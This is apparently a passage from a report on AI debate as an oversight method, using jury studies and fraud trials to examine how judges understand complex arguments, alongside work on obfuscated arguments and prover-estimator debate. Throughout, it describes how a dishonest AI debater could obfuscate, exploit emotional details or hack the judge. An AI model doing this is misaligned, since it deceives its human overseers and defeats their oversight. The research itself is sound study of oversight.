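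The jurors' assessments of their own understanding were not very informative. Nearly all said they understood the case well or very well, including one or two whom the other jurors consistently thought had understood less. Taking notes was not a reliable sign of understanding either. One juror who took few or no notes, preferring to mark up the documents, showed good recall at the group session, and the others described this juror as "on the ball".

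### Why the trial collapsed

HMCPSI concluded that the case had been manageable but had gone on too long, and it did not blame the jury. By March 2005, jurors would have had to assess disputed evidence they had heard a year or even 18 months earlier, and in law no jury was considered able to remember it well enough. This was a general legal judgement, and HMCPSI treated whether these particular jurors remembered enough as a separate question.

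Much of the trial's length came from the second charge, that the defendants had conspired to defraud London Underground over claims for extra payment. The police had decided not to investigate whether anyone had made a dishonest claim, partly to avoid being overwhelmed by documents. The prosecution instead asked the jury to infer from the defendants' possession of confidential papers that they meant to misuse them. The defence responded by trying to show that nobody had used the papers, and that many could not have been used in the way alleged, which meant going through them in detail with witnesses. Evidence on this charge was spread over about ten months. HMCPSI estimated that without it the prosecution would have finished in October 2003 instead of August 2004.

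The court also sat very little. In January 2004, the jury sat on 15 of the 18 available days, averaging less than two hours a day, so it heard under 29 hours of evidence out of a possible 81. Legal arguments, illnesses and holidays caused many of the gaps. Then a defendant fell ill soon after he started testifying, and he gave only five days of evidence in five months.

People on both sides of the argument about juries cited the case, but HMCPSI thought it too unusual to support either. The case does show that how much evidence a fact-finder has to absorb depends partly on how precisely the question is stated. Because the police avoided investigating whether any claim was false, the jury had to sit through months of evidence on a vaguer question. The same could happen in an AI debate about whether a company's accounts are "misleading" if nobody specifies which entry is supposed to be wrong.

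### Fraud trials in New Zealand

The Jubilee Line research covers a single jury, whereas Young and colleagues studied 48 trials across New Zealand in 1998. They deliberately included a significant number of long fraud trials and other potentially complex cases. They observed the start of each trial and the closing speeches, read the evidence record, and asked the trial judge what verdict he or she would have given. They then interviewed 312 of the 575 jurors, an average of six or seven per trial, as soon as possible after the verdict. Since several jurors described the same deliberations, the researchers could compare their accounts.

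Some juries had particular difficulty with fraud, but others had none, and some trials that did not involve fraud caused serious problems. The New Zealand Law Commission took this to suggest that a fraud charge is not in itself a good reason to do without a jury. However, the longest trial in the sample lasted less than six weeks, and the Commission acknowledged that none was nearly as long or complex as the country's largest fraud trials, such as the prosecution over the collapse of the investment company Equiticorp.

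In five trials, at least one juror could not understand the evidence. In five other trials, all with technical evidence, individual jurors' limitations also caused problems, and seem to have contributed to perverse or compromise verdicts in two trials and a deadlock in a third. Eight of the jurors did not understand English well enough to participate properly.

Many of the difficulties came from how lawyers and courts organised the trial. Jurors were confused when lawyers spent too long on undisputed matters, asked questions in cross-examination without making clear why the answers mattered, or arranged the evidence around the legal ingredients of the charge instead of telling the story in order. The Jubilee Line jurors had made similar complaints about the defence. In a debate experiment, such confusion would show up as errors by the judge, even though a clearer debater might have prevented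 it.

A number of juries also had real difficulty with the legal concepts of "reasonable doubt" and "intent", which matter a great deal in a fraud case. The Commission also cites an Australian survey in which more than half of jurors understood legal terms and complex facts most of the time, but fewer than 20% understood them thoroughly. Jurors generally understood less in longer trials, and those with more education understood more.

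Trial judges who handle serious fraud are more positive. In *Jury power*, Zander (2007) describes interviews that Robert Julian, a New York judge, held with English judges who had tried Serious Fraud Office cases. The English judges wanted to keep juries for these trials and believed that juries could cope. Their opinion deserves some weight because they have watched jurors for months and read their questions. But they never hear the deliberations, so their confidence probably depends a good deal on whether they agreed with the verdicts.

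### A jury that agreed on the facts

In November 2025, a New York jury failed to reach a verdict on two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, whom prosecutors accused of stealing about $25m in cryptocurrency. The case was extremely technical. It concerned Ethereum, a network that records cryptocurrency trades in a shared public ledger. Some traders on Ethereum run "sandwich bots", programs that look for someone else's pending purchase, buy just before it to push up the price, and sell just after it. In 12 seconds, the brothers baited these bots with trades of their own and exploited a flaw in widely used software to take the money the bots had put in.

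According to Yona's *Jury Deadlocked on Alleged Cryptocurrency Heist by MIT-Educated Brothers*, the brothers never denied doing this but argued that it was a legitimate trading strategy in an unregulated market. The jury had to decide whether the brothers had deliberately deceived anyone, much as the jury in the warehouse case has to decide whether the finance director was dishonest.

After a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, the jurors told the judge, Jessica Clarke, that they could not agree. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that half of them had broken down in tears at one point and that some had gone several nights without sleep. A juror interviewed afterwards said the jury agreed about the facts but struggled to apply the law to them.

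The law was hard to apply. The lawyers had argued over what the brothers needed to have known. Clarke told the jury that "wrongful" meant having a bad purpose and that the brothers did not need to know their actions were illegal, according to DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared in ‘MEV bros’*. Jurors then had to decide what counts as a bad purpose in a market where other traders were already using programs to try to take advantage of one another.

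Prosecutors asked for a new trial, but in November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. She ruled that the evidence, even when read as favourably as possible to the prosecution, did not show that the brothers had made a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement or deception that mattered to the victims' decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*). She described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law.

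One juror's account is weak evidence of what all twelve understood, and nobody tested whether they had the facts right. Anyone counting verdicts would record this jury as a failure, but the acquittal makes it harder to blame the deadlock on an inability to follow the technical evidence. The jurors had got stuck on whether the agreed facts were fraud, and a year later an experienced lawyer concluded that those facts could not amount to fraud.

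### Why the findings differ

The discouraging results from the Roskill experiment and the encouraging ones from the Jubilee Line jurors can both be right, because the researchers measured different things under different conditions.

| | Logie and colleagues | Lloyd-Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| What people heard | A 90-minute extract | Evidence spread over 21 months |
| Background | Little or none | A five-day prosecution opening and everything after it |
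| Chance to discuss | Not part of the experiment's purpose | Frequent discussion in the jury room |
| What counted as understanding | Recall and grasp of crucial details | Familiarity with the charges, issues and evidence |
| Whose understanding | Each listener's | Mainly the group's |

Repetition probably explains some of the gap. A juror who misses a point may hear it again from another witness, then again in the closing speeches. The repetition bored the Jubilee Line jurors, but it may also have helped them remember the case.

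Jurors also benefit from pooling what they know. Suppose each juror has a one-in-five chance of grasping some difficult point. If these chances were independent, at least one member of a jury of twelve would grasp it 93% of the time, since $1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93$. They aren't independent, because a bad explanation tends to confuse everyone at once, and a juror who understands the point still has to convince the others. Even so, a jury can understand a case much better than its average member, whereas the judge of an AI debate often works alone and would have only the one-in-five chance.

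Jurors can also follow a case without remembering its details. A juror can know that the accountants disagree about whether the pumps were ready to ship but forget which stock record listed them. That may be good enough if the juror can check the record. It is much riskier if the case depends on a small discrepancy between two records that nobody points out again.

The evidence suggests that ordinary people can usually follow the outline of a financial dispute when they have time and can discuss it, though individuals miss a lot and are poor at reporting what they missed. It doesn't show that jurors can cope with every fraud case. The encouraging studies rely heavily on what jurors said about themselves, the Jubilee Line jurors never had to reach a verdict, and the New Zealand trials were fairly short.

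### Testing what the judge of a debate understood

AI debate experiments mostly record the judge's verdict and sometimes their confidence. The jury research suggests also testing understanding separately, because accuracy can be well above chance even when most judges are confused. Suppose a share $u$ of judges understand the dispute and always choose the right answer, while the rest toss a coin. Accuracy is then $u + (1-u)/2$, so it reaches 70% when only 40% of judges understand the dispute. Real judges also bring prior knowledge and biases, so the true share could be higher or lower.

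People's confidence is only a partial guide to how well they understand, since those who heard a lone AI consultant became more confident without becoming more accurate. The Jubilee Line jurors' descriptions of their own understanding also did not show who had really followed the case.

A test for the warehouse debate could ask the judge to explain why the defence accountant thinks the sales belonged in December, and to name the condition on which the two sides disagree. It could also ask whether the answer would change if the emails showed that the company, not its customers, had suggested storing the pumps. A judge who just liked one debater's style would have trouble with that question. The test could also ask what the judge thinks a debater has to establish to win, because the New York jurors apparently agreed on the facts but were stuck on the standard.

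An overseer could mark most of these answers against the transcript without knowing which debater was right. Kenton and colleagues could therefore have used a drop in the judge's understanding as a warning of the judge hacking in their runs without a critic, even if they had not had the correct answers.

The debaters' rewards would have to be independent of the judge's test score. If a debater were rewarded more when the judge passed, training would encourage it to coach the judge on likely questions, and the score would stop measuring understanding. The test is also harder to mark when the judge explains an argument in unfamiliar words. Each debater could check whether the judge had described its case fairly, but a debater that expected to lose might reject a fair description to void the result.

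A judge can also understand both sides and still choose wrongly, just as a juror can follow the accounting but convict because they dislike finance directors. Researchers would therefore need to measure how much a comprehension test improves verdicts. They could add one to a debate experiment with known answers, then compare judges who reported the same confidence but scored differently on the test. If the high scorers were no more accurate, there would be little reason to filter verdicts by test score.

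## Can an advocate win by making the case too complicated to follow?

In October 2003, nearly four months into the Jubilee Line trial, the jurors sent the judge a note asking about the defence barristers, "don't they think they've made their point?" The barristers had given one example after another, with the same question and answer each time.

The examples came from documents called C4s, in which London Underground's engineers and surveyors estimated what contractors might claim for extra work. Staff summarised the figures in shorter reports. Prosecutors wanted the jury to infer fraud from a set of confidential papers that included 71 of these reports, but they had not studied the C4s and could not identify any report that anyone had used.

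According to HMCPSI, the defence felt it had to go through every C4, because otherwise the prosecution could say the inference still held for the ones left out. The barristers had about 60 files for one witness and cross-examined him for 13 days, taking turns so the jury heard different voices. At the end of each file, they asked whether anything in it showed that someone had used the report to London Underground's disadvantage. He usually answered that he couldn't tell.

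On 6 January 2004, a juror sent in what Lloyd-Bostock calls the "smokescreen" question. The defence took it as a sign that the jury had not understood the issues, though Lloyd-Bostock points out that perhaps nobody had made them clear. The juror later wrote again to say the relevance of the cross-examination was now clear, and apologised for interrupting.

So the defence had a reason for all this detail. But barristers who only wanted to wear the jury out could have opened the same files and asked the same question. Jurors could tell the difference only if they knew what the prosecution could still argue about the unopened files, which is a point of legal tactics. If they hold the tedium against the defence, they may punish a defendant because the charge was vague, but jurors who assume that every detail is necessary are easy to obstruct. The prosecution was already suspicious before the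 trial, when it warned the court about "setting the jury to bark up the wrong tree".

### What overload does to verdicts

Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) showed adults eligible for jury service different versions of a video of a complicated civil trial. They varied how much information the trial contained and how complex the witnesses' language was.

Jurors blamed the defendant less as the number of people suing went up, although the evidence pointed the other way. Complex language did not affect what jurors remembered, but they matched compensation to the severity of each person's injuries only when there was less information and the witnesses spoke more simply.

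In that trial, overload helped one side instead of just making verdicts more random. Adding plaintiffs also changes the case, so the amount of information may not be the only cause. The finding about language matters more for testing judges, because a memory test would not have revealed the problem. In the warehouse case, a juror might remember what every customer's email said and still treat the genuine storage requests the same as the doubtful ones.

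Technical language doesn't always help the side with the weaker case. In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence* (Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues, 2001), 120 mock jurors heard different versions of another civil trial. Verdicts favoured the plaintiffs when the evidence was clearly on their side and the experts used technical language.

Both experiments used civil trials. In a criminal trial, the defence has more reason to confuse jurors, since jurors who can't follow the case are supposed to acquit. In an AI debate, whichever debater is better at confusing the judge could have the advantage.

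### How little a judge needs to check

A judge can decide a complicated case without understanding all of it if an opponent can point to where it goes wrong. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how few bits (single yes-or-no pieces of information) the judge then has to read.

One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or names one step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge reads the number of the step Bob named, Alice's result for that step, and the two inputs it depends on. For a computation of $s$ steps, the judge reads about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, which is about 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion.

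Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that the judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on every bit of an $n$-bit input, the judge has to read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits. For every problem that debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

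These numbers don't measure how hard each check is. A step in the proof is a single logical operation, whereas deciding whether one pump was ready to ship could take a judge all afternoon. The proof also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find a bad step if there is one, but real debaters may not be able to.

### When nobody can find the mistake

Suppose the £10m of December sales in the warehouse case covers 400 pumps at £25,000 each. A debater argues that the company was entitled to book the full amount, and relies on 400 entries in the stock records. Each entry lists a particular pump as set aside for a customer and ready to ship, but one of the entries is false.

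A judge who checks 20 of the 400 entries at random will find the false one 5% of the time. If the opponent can point to it, the judge needs only one check. But an opponent who knows only that one entry is false can do no better than the judge, who would have to check 380 entries for a 95% chance of finding it. The halving method that worked for the ledger doesn't help either, because the opponent has to say which half contains the mistake.

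The opponent might know that something is wrong because a count on 31 December found only 399 pumps. The first debater can reply that the people counting must have missed one. Each side then claims the other's evidence contains an error, but neither can say where.

Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They found it at OpenAI in 2020 while running debates on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. They had already countered several other dishonest tactics, for example by using cross-examination to expose answers that shifted during the debate, but they had no solution for obfuscated arguments.

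A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the mistake is. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then defend that claim with another one chosen the same way, and keep going. Either the debater ends up defending something true, or the argument gathers enough false claims to support almost anything. Cross-examination doesn't expose the false claims because the debater can't identify them either.

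Honest arguments can look as complicated as ones meant to confuse. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each reached about 30 claims before it was half finished. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example comes from mathematics. A quick test can prove that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can split the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, then claim that neither range contains one. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could also factor the number, which is too hard for ordinary computers if the number is large enough. Barnes and Christiano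 thought a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since the proof behind the quick test is much easier to check than the search for factors, but they found no such clue in the physics arguments.

The honest debater may not be able to write out a complete argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could judge is far too long to produce. Human experts have a similar problem. An accountant who has seen hundreds of year-end accounts may be right to be 90% sure that a particular set is false, but unable to justify that confidence in steps a juror could check.

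Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw when the argument is wrong. The argument therefore has to be either short enough for such checks to work or robust enough that it fails only when many of its claims are false.

### Making the long argument carry the doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. It works as follows:

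1. Alice, the prover, answers yes or no to the question. Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the question into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that claim down in turn, and the two of them continue until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.
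5. At each level, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses if she got it wrong. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.

At each level before the last, Bob's error is the gap between his estimate for a claim and the estimate implied by his estimates for its parts. At the last level, it is the gap between his estimate and the human judge's answer. The stakes rise at each level, so Bob can't gain by lying early and correcting himself later. Alice also gets an opening reward if Bob's first estimate supports her answer.

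In the warehouse debate, Alice defends the 400 entries. Bob knows that one is false but not which, so he rejects her overall claim and gives each entry a 399 in 400 chance of being true. Alice picks an entry and says Bob's estimate is too low. The judge checks the entry and finds it true, but Bob was off by only a quarter of a percentage point, so Alice earns almost nothing.

If Alice is right and all 400 entries are true, Bob can give exactly the same estimates, and she still can't show that any of them is off by more than a quarter of a point. The protocol can't distinguish the two situations, so it rejects both arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider it safer to reject a correct answer than to reward a false one.

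To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any small set of claims. In the proof, an argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each supporting claim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. A lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. The table shows how $\rho$ changes with the question when Alice claims that all 400 entries are true.

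| True entries needed for Alice's answer to be right | False entries if her answer is wrong | $\rho$ | Chance that 20 random checks find a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | At least 1 | 400 | 5% |
| At least 390 | At least 11 | 36 | At least 44% |
| At least 360 | At least 41 | 10 | At least 89% |
| At least 200 | At least 201 | 2 | Over 99.9% |

So the wording of the question matters a great deal. This kind of debate is very unlikely to settle "Was every pump ready to ship?" It may be able to settle "Were enough pumps ready to lift profit above the forecast?", unless the company beat its forecast by so little that a single pump could change the answer.

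The guarantee has other conditions. An honest Alice must know whether each claim she relies on is true. Bob may need more computing power than Alice, and in the proof, the amount he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims he estimates at once. Alice would therefore have to divide the 400 entries into small groups over several levels, which wouldn't make her argument any sturdier. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the debaters could still reach the wrong answer on a particular one.

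The proof also doesn't give developers a way to train Bob. It shows that a good enough Bob exists by describing a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it when those answers are unknown. It doesn't cover systematic errors by the human judge at the last level. The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and a July 2026 version corrected it.

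*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed some of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her answer into claims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more to the conclusion, and they repeat the process with that claim. After $d$ levels, a person checks the remaining claim.

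If Alice's original answer is wrong, this procedure catches her with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. When $\rho$ is small, repeating the debate a manageable number of times will very likely catch her. Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which claims are false. The guarantee applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does.

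Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can consult human judgement only by asking for one answer at a time. When every entry has to be true, as with the 400 here, the number somebody has to check grows in proportion to the total. This is consistent with the result that a judge needs to read only a few bits, because the count includes the opponent's checks as well as the judge's.

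### What courts do about it

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove its case, so it corresponds to Alice. Rejecting a fragile argument then means acquitting the defendant, and criminal courts prefer wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions. But if the finance director had to prove that all 400 entries were true, the same rule could lead to an honest person being convicted. The Jubilee Line defendants were in a similar position, since they effectively had to show that they hadn't used any of the reports.

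Courts can ask the prosecution to narrow its case. The jurors' October note led to a week of argument and negotiation, according to HMCPSI. The prosecution then conceded that the C4s would not prove that anyone had used the reports, and the defence agreed to deal with only 15 of them. But the prosecution still wanted the jury to infer from other evidence that the reports had been used. In June 2004 it finally listed the reports it said the defendants could have used, although HMCPSI thought the court could have had such a list before the trial began.

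On the day the trial collapsed, the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary, issued guidance on managing long cases. It encourages trial judges to ask prosecutors why they have rejected a shorter way of presenting a case, and to persuade them to drop charges or defendants that are not worth pursuing. Most of these practices already existed, and HMCPSI believed that the trial would probably not have ended as it did if the court and lawyers had followed them.

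The drawback of narrowing a case is that the court never rules on the parts left out. HMCPSI thought this would have mattered little in the Jubilee Line case, because the second charge added little to the alleged wrongdoing. It could matter more in the warehouse case. If prosecutors charged the finance director over only the 20 most suspicious pumps, the jury might never learn that the other 380 sales were genuine, a fact that would make an honest mistake more believable.

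Sampling keeps the whole allegation but examines only part of the evidence. The 15 C4s were such a sample, apparently chosen by the prosecution's own witness. He seems to have picked them because their figures were London Underground's internal estimates, which a contractor would not otherwise have known. They therefore illustrated the prosecution's theory well but were a poor guide to the other C4s, some of which contained only figures the contractors had supplied. A random sample would be fairer but, as with the 400 entries, could easily miss a rare problem.

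The trial judge also considered limiting the time for cross-examination. A time limit, like the word limits in debate training, would stop an advocate from overwhelming the jury with detail, but it would also cut short a defence that needed to cover every file.

A court can also split a case into separate trials. Four other defendants in the Jubilee Line case were due to face a later trial, which the prosecution abandoned when the first one collapsed. Splitting gives each jury less to remember, but no jury sees all the evidence. Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem when they made debaters choose one claim at a time to argue about. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, and the opponent could not challenge the overall impression. They fixed this by always giving the opponent the option to argue about which answer the claims supported as a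 whole.

Separate juries can't connect evidence that is split between them. If one jury saw the company's stock records and another saw its emails about the profit forecast, neither would notice that customers started asking the company to store their pumps the day after it realised it would miss the forecast.

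## How do lay people choose between experts who disagree?

The jurors in the warehouse trial don't know the accounting rules, so they hear from two accountants, but they still have to decide which accountant is right about the rules. According to *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), the American judge Learned Hand raised this problem in 1901.

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish two ways people judge expert testimony. Listeners can weigh its content, asking whether the argument is coherent and fits the evidence, or they can rely on cues such as the expert's credentials, clarity, confidence or fee. People tend to rely on cues when the subject doesn't affect them or when they can't follow the argument. Jurors usually take their job seriously, so the main concern is that they may not be able to follow the argument.

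Relying on cues such as credentials is sometimes reasonable. If a professor of accounting disagrees with someone who took a weekend course, a juror who can't follow either of them should probably believe the professor. But both sides in a big fraud trial can usually find well-qualified experts, so credentials don't help much in deciding who is right. They help even less in an AI debate between two copies of the same model, where a judge who can't follow the arguments can only judge the debaters by their style.

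### Credentials and technical language

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested when jurors rely on credentials. They showed 54 people a one-hour video of an invented civil trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A scientist testified for each side, and the researchers varied only the worker's expert, who had either degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications.

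He also used either technical or plainer language. Asked about animal studies, for example, he said either that PCBs caused "hepatomegaly" in monkeys or that they caused liver disease. Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that both versions gave the same information.

| Worker's expert | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused the illness |
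|---|---|---|
| Prestigious, technical language | 91% | 96% |
| Less prestigious, technical language | 64% | 49% |
| Prestigious, plain language | 64% | 53% |
| Less prestigious, plain language | 83% | 70% |

The expert's credentials made a large difference when he used technical language. When he spoke plainly, the version with less prestigious credentials seemed more convincing, though that could be due to chance. Each group had only 12 to 16 people, so a few votes account for the gap in verdicts. The probability estimates are better evidence because they record more than a yes or no from each person.

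The prestigious expert was also far more convincing when he was harder to understand. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this and could only speculate about why. If the effect holds more generally, prestigious experts have an incentive to be hard to understand.

Participants correctly answered about 7 out of 10 true-or-false questions about the trial, and scores didn't clearly differ between the groups. Remembering what the expert said evidently didn't stop people from being influenced by who he was. However, nobody cross-examined the experts, and participants voted without discussing the case.

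Researchers could easily adapt this design to AI debate by showing some judges an argument in technical language and others a plain version with the same content. If the verdicts differ, the judges are responding to the wording. This check would work even on questions whose answers nobody knows, as long as someone can confirm that the two versions are equivalent.

### What real jurors pay attention to

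Other researchers think jurors mostly engage with the content of expert testimony. Shari Seidman Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues studied fifty civil juries in Arizona, where jurors can question witnesses. According to Hans, the jurors asked experts 257 questions, and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third of the questions were about causation, and others were about the basis for an expert's conclusions. Video of the deliberations showed that jurors did mention credentials, but they tried to work out whether the experts' claims were accurate. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

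In *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and similarly found that the jurors considered both the expert and what the expert said.

This is good evidence that jurors try to weigh the content of expert testimony, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Lawyers go through an expert's credentials before the testimony starts, so jurors have little need to ask about them. The jurors who ask questions may also be the ones who follow the testimony best. People also don't always know what persuaded them. Cooper and colleagues' participants rated the technical argument itself as stronger when it came from the more prestigious expert.

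The two sides partly agree, because Cooper and colleagues also found that people relied on content when they could understand it. The Arizona jurors had more chances to understand it than Cooper's participants did, since they could ask questions and talk to each other.

A jury that weighs content carefully can still go wrong if nobody presents the other side. Richard Lempert, a legal sociologist, examined thirteen complex jury trials and considered eleven of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. He blamed the weaker verdicts largely on the lawyers and the court. In a trial about asbestosis, a lung disease, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets worse over time. The defence called no witness to explain that its course varies, so the jurors assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected and set compensation on that basis.

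### Does an opposing expert help?

The US Supreme Court has assumed that an opposing expert can protect jurors from bad science. Its 1993 *Daubert* decision made trial judges responsible for screening scientific evidence and listed contradictory evidence and cross-examination among the safeguards against any flawed research that got through.

In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps lay people judge the quality of research. Members of the public read about a trial in which the defence expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version criticised the research methods. Hans reports that the opposing expert made participants more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was sound. Participants noticed some difference between the sound and flawed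 research, but the opposing expert did not make them better at distinguishing the two.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, found the same general scepticism in studies using other material, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. She also tried several ways of making the opposing expert more useful, but the results were inconclusive.

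In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera summarises research in which an opposing expert made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research at issue, and the jurors then doubted both experts. This reaction may be reasonable if lawyers attack good and bad evidence alike. Kovera and two colleagues gave lawyers a description of an expert's study and varied its quality. Whatever the quality, 95% of the lawyers said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and they questioned the design of the good study as often as that of the flawed ones. If one side will always object, jurors learn nothing from the fact that it has objected. They still have to judge whether the objection is correct, which was the original difficulty.

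Kovera describes two exceptions. An opposing expert did help when they used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws and explain why these undermined the other expert's conclusions. Cross-examination helped jurors recognise that a study had no control group (people to compare with those it tested), but not that a study had measured the wrong thing or that a psychological test was unreliable. A missing control group may be easier to expose because jurors can see for themselves that there isn't one once someone points it out.

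In an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett, a defence expert could cancel out the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by testifying that the print was too poor to support a conclusion, or that it ruled out the defendant. Testimony about methods and error rates was less effective. The experiment shows that a rebuttal can persuade jurors, but to show that it improves their judgement, researchers would also have to check that the same rebuttal fails when the fingerprint evidence is good.

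### Judging auditors by the outcome

The experiments closest to a fraud trial concern auditors, the accountants who check a company's accounts. If an auditor misses a fraud, investors may sue, and jurors must decide whether the audit was careful enough. An auditor can't know in advance how much investors will lose, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to how careful the audit was.

Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, varied audit quality and the severity of the consequences. Mock jurors evaluated better audits more favorably when the consequences were moderate, but when the consequences were severe, they demanded a higher standard of care and judged the better audits as harshly as the worse ones.

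Jurors may also base their standard of care on the audit they are judging, as Maksymov and Nelson (2017) found in four experiments reported in *Malleable Standards of Care Required by Jurors When Assessing Auditor Negligence*. In one experiment, testing a larger sample made jurors less likely to find the auditors negligent. But it also led jurors to think that careful auditors should test more, which offset some of the benefit to the auditors.

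Not every study finds an effect of losses. In an experiment reported in *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?* (Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence, 2011), jurors were harsher on auditors who had relied on an accounting standard based on broad principles rather than detailed rules, however severe the losses were.

Where the outcome does affect jurors' judgments, a simple instruction might reduce the effect. Kadous (2001), in *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, suspected that jurors felt bad about the losses and mistook that feeling for evidence of blame. She gave some of them an instruction designed to discredit the feeling as a guide, and the effect disappeared. An accompanying commentary, *Discussion of "Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases"* (2001), raised concerns about the theory,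 design and analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

AI debaters could exploit the same weakness. In the warehouse debate, one debater could quote a pensioner who lost her savings when the company's shares collapsed. The quotation might be genuine, but it would be irrelevant to whether the company could book the sales in December. Researchers could measure the problem by adding such details to some debates and seeing whether the verdicts change.

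### The expert who texted for help

Saul Haydon Rowe was a prosecution expert in the trials over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' daily estimates of what they would pay to borrow. Prosecutors accused Barclays traders of conspiring to move the rate in their own favour with help from the colleagues who submitted the bank's estimates. Rowe's job was to explain banking to the jury. A defence barrister said the Serious Fraud Office paid Rowe more than £400,000 over several trials.

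According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Pabon, R v* (2018), the defence tried to restrict Rowe's evidence before a 2016 trial because he had never traded the products in question. The trial judge allowed most of it and left the defence to expose any gaps in his knowledge through cross-examination. At the end of Rowe's first day of testimony, the judge told him not to discuss the case with anyone.

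Within an hour, Rowe had texted an interest-rate trader to offer her half an hour's paid work that evening, because he needed help interpreting an email about short-term interest rate (STIR) trading. "I don't know the usual trades STIR people put on but I am learning," he told her. He exchanged about 26 messages with her and another trader before he resumed his testimony the next day. He had also sent them case papers and questions before the trial, and a partner at his firm had secretly drafted parts of his report.

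The jury convicted three men, including the trader Alex Pabon, and could not agree on two others. Defence lawyers discovered Rowe's secret helpers when those two defendants were retried in 2017. While he was giving evidence, they pressed him to disclose his correspondence, and he handed over emails and later text messages. A member of one defendant's legal team then phoned the two traders who had helped him. They said Rowe had never told them he was an expert witness in a criminal trial. Under cross-examination, Rowe accepted that some of the questions had been beyond his expertise. The jury acquitted both defendants.

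The jurors in 2016 had no way to discover this. Rowe had signed a declaration that he understood his duties, and the court had allowed him to testify as an expert, which *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* suggests jurors often treat as a sign of credibility. Weighing the content of his testimony would not have helped much, because he was getting answers from people who knew the subject. Prosecutors argued that even at the appeal, Pabon had not identified anything fundamentally wrong in Rowe's evidence. Pabon's barrister had cut short his cross-examination of Rowe because he had no proof of the gaps in Rowe's knowledge.

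The Court of Appeal condemned Rowe's conduct but upheld Pabon's conviction. Most of Rowe's evidence was undisputed background, and the real issue was whether Pabon had been dishonest. Rowe had also wanted to testify that no trader at a major bank could have been unaware that LIBOR had to be set independently. The trial judge refused to allow that testimony, and the Court of Appeal said its decision might well have been different if he had allowed it.

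In October 2026, the same court quashed the convictions of Pabon and four other traders for a different reason. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) attributes the decision to legal errors and misdirection of the jury. The Associated Press's *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed* (2026) reports that the UK Supreme Court overturned two similar convictions in 2025 because trial judges had given jurors inaccurate instructions.

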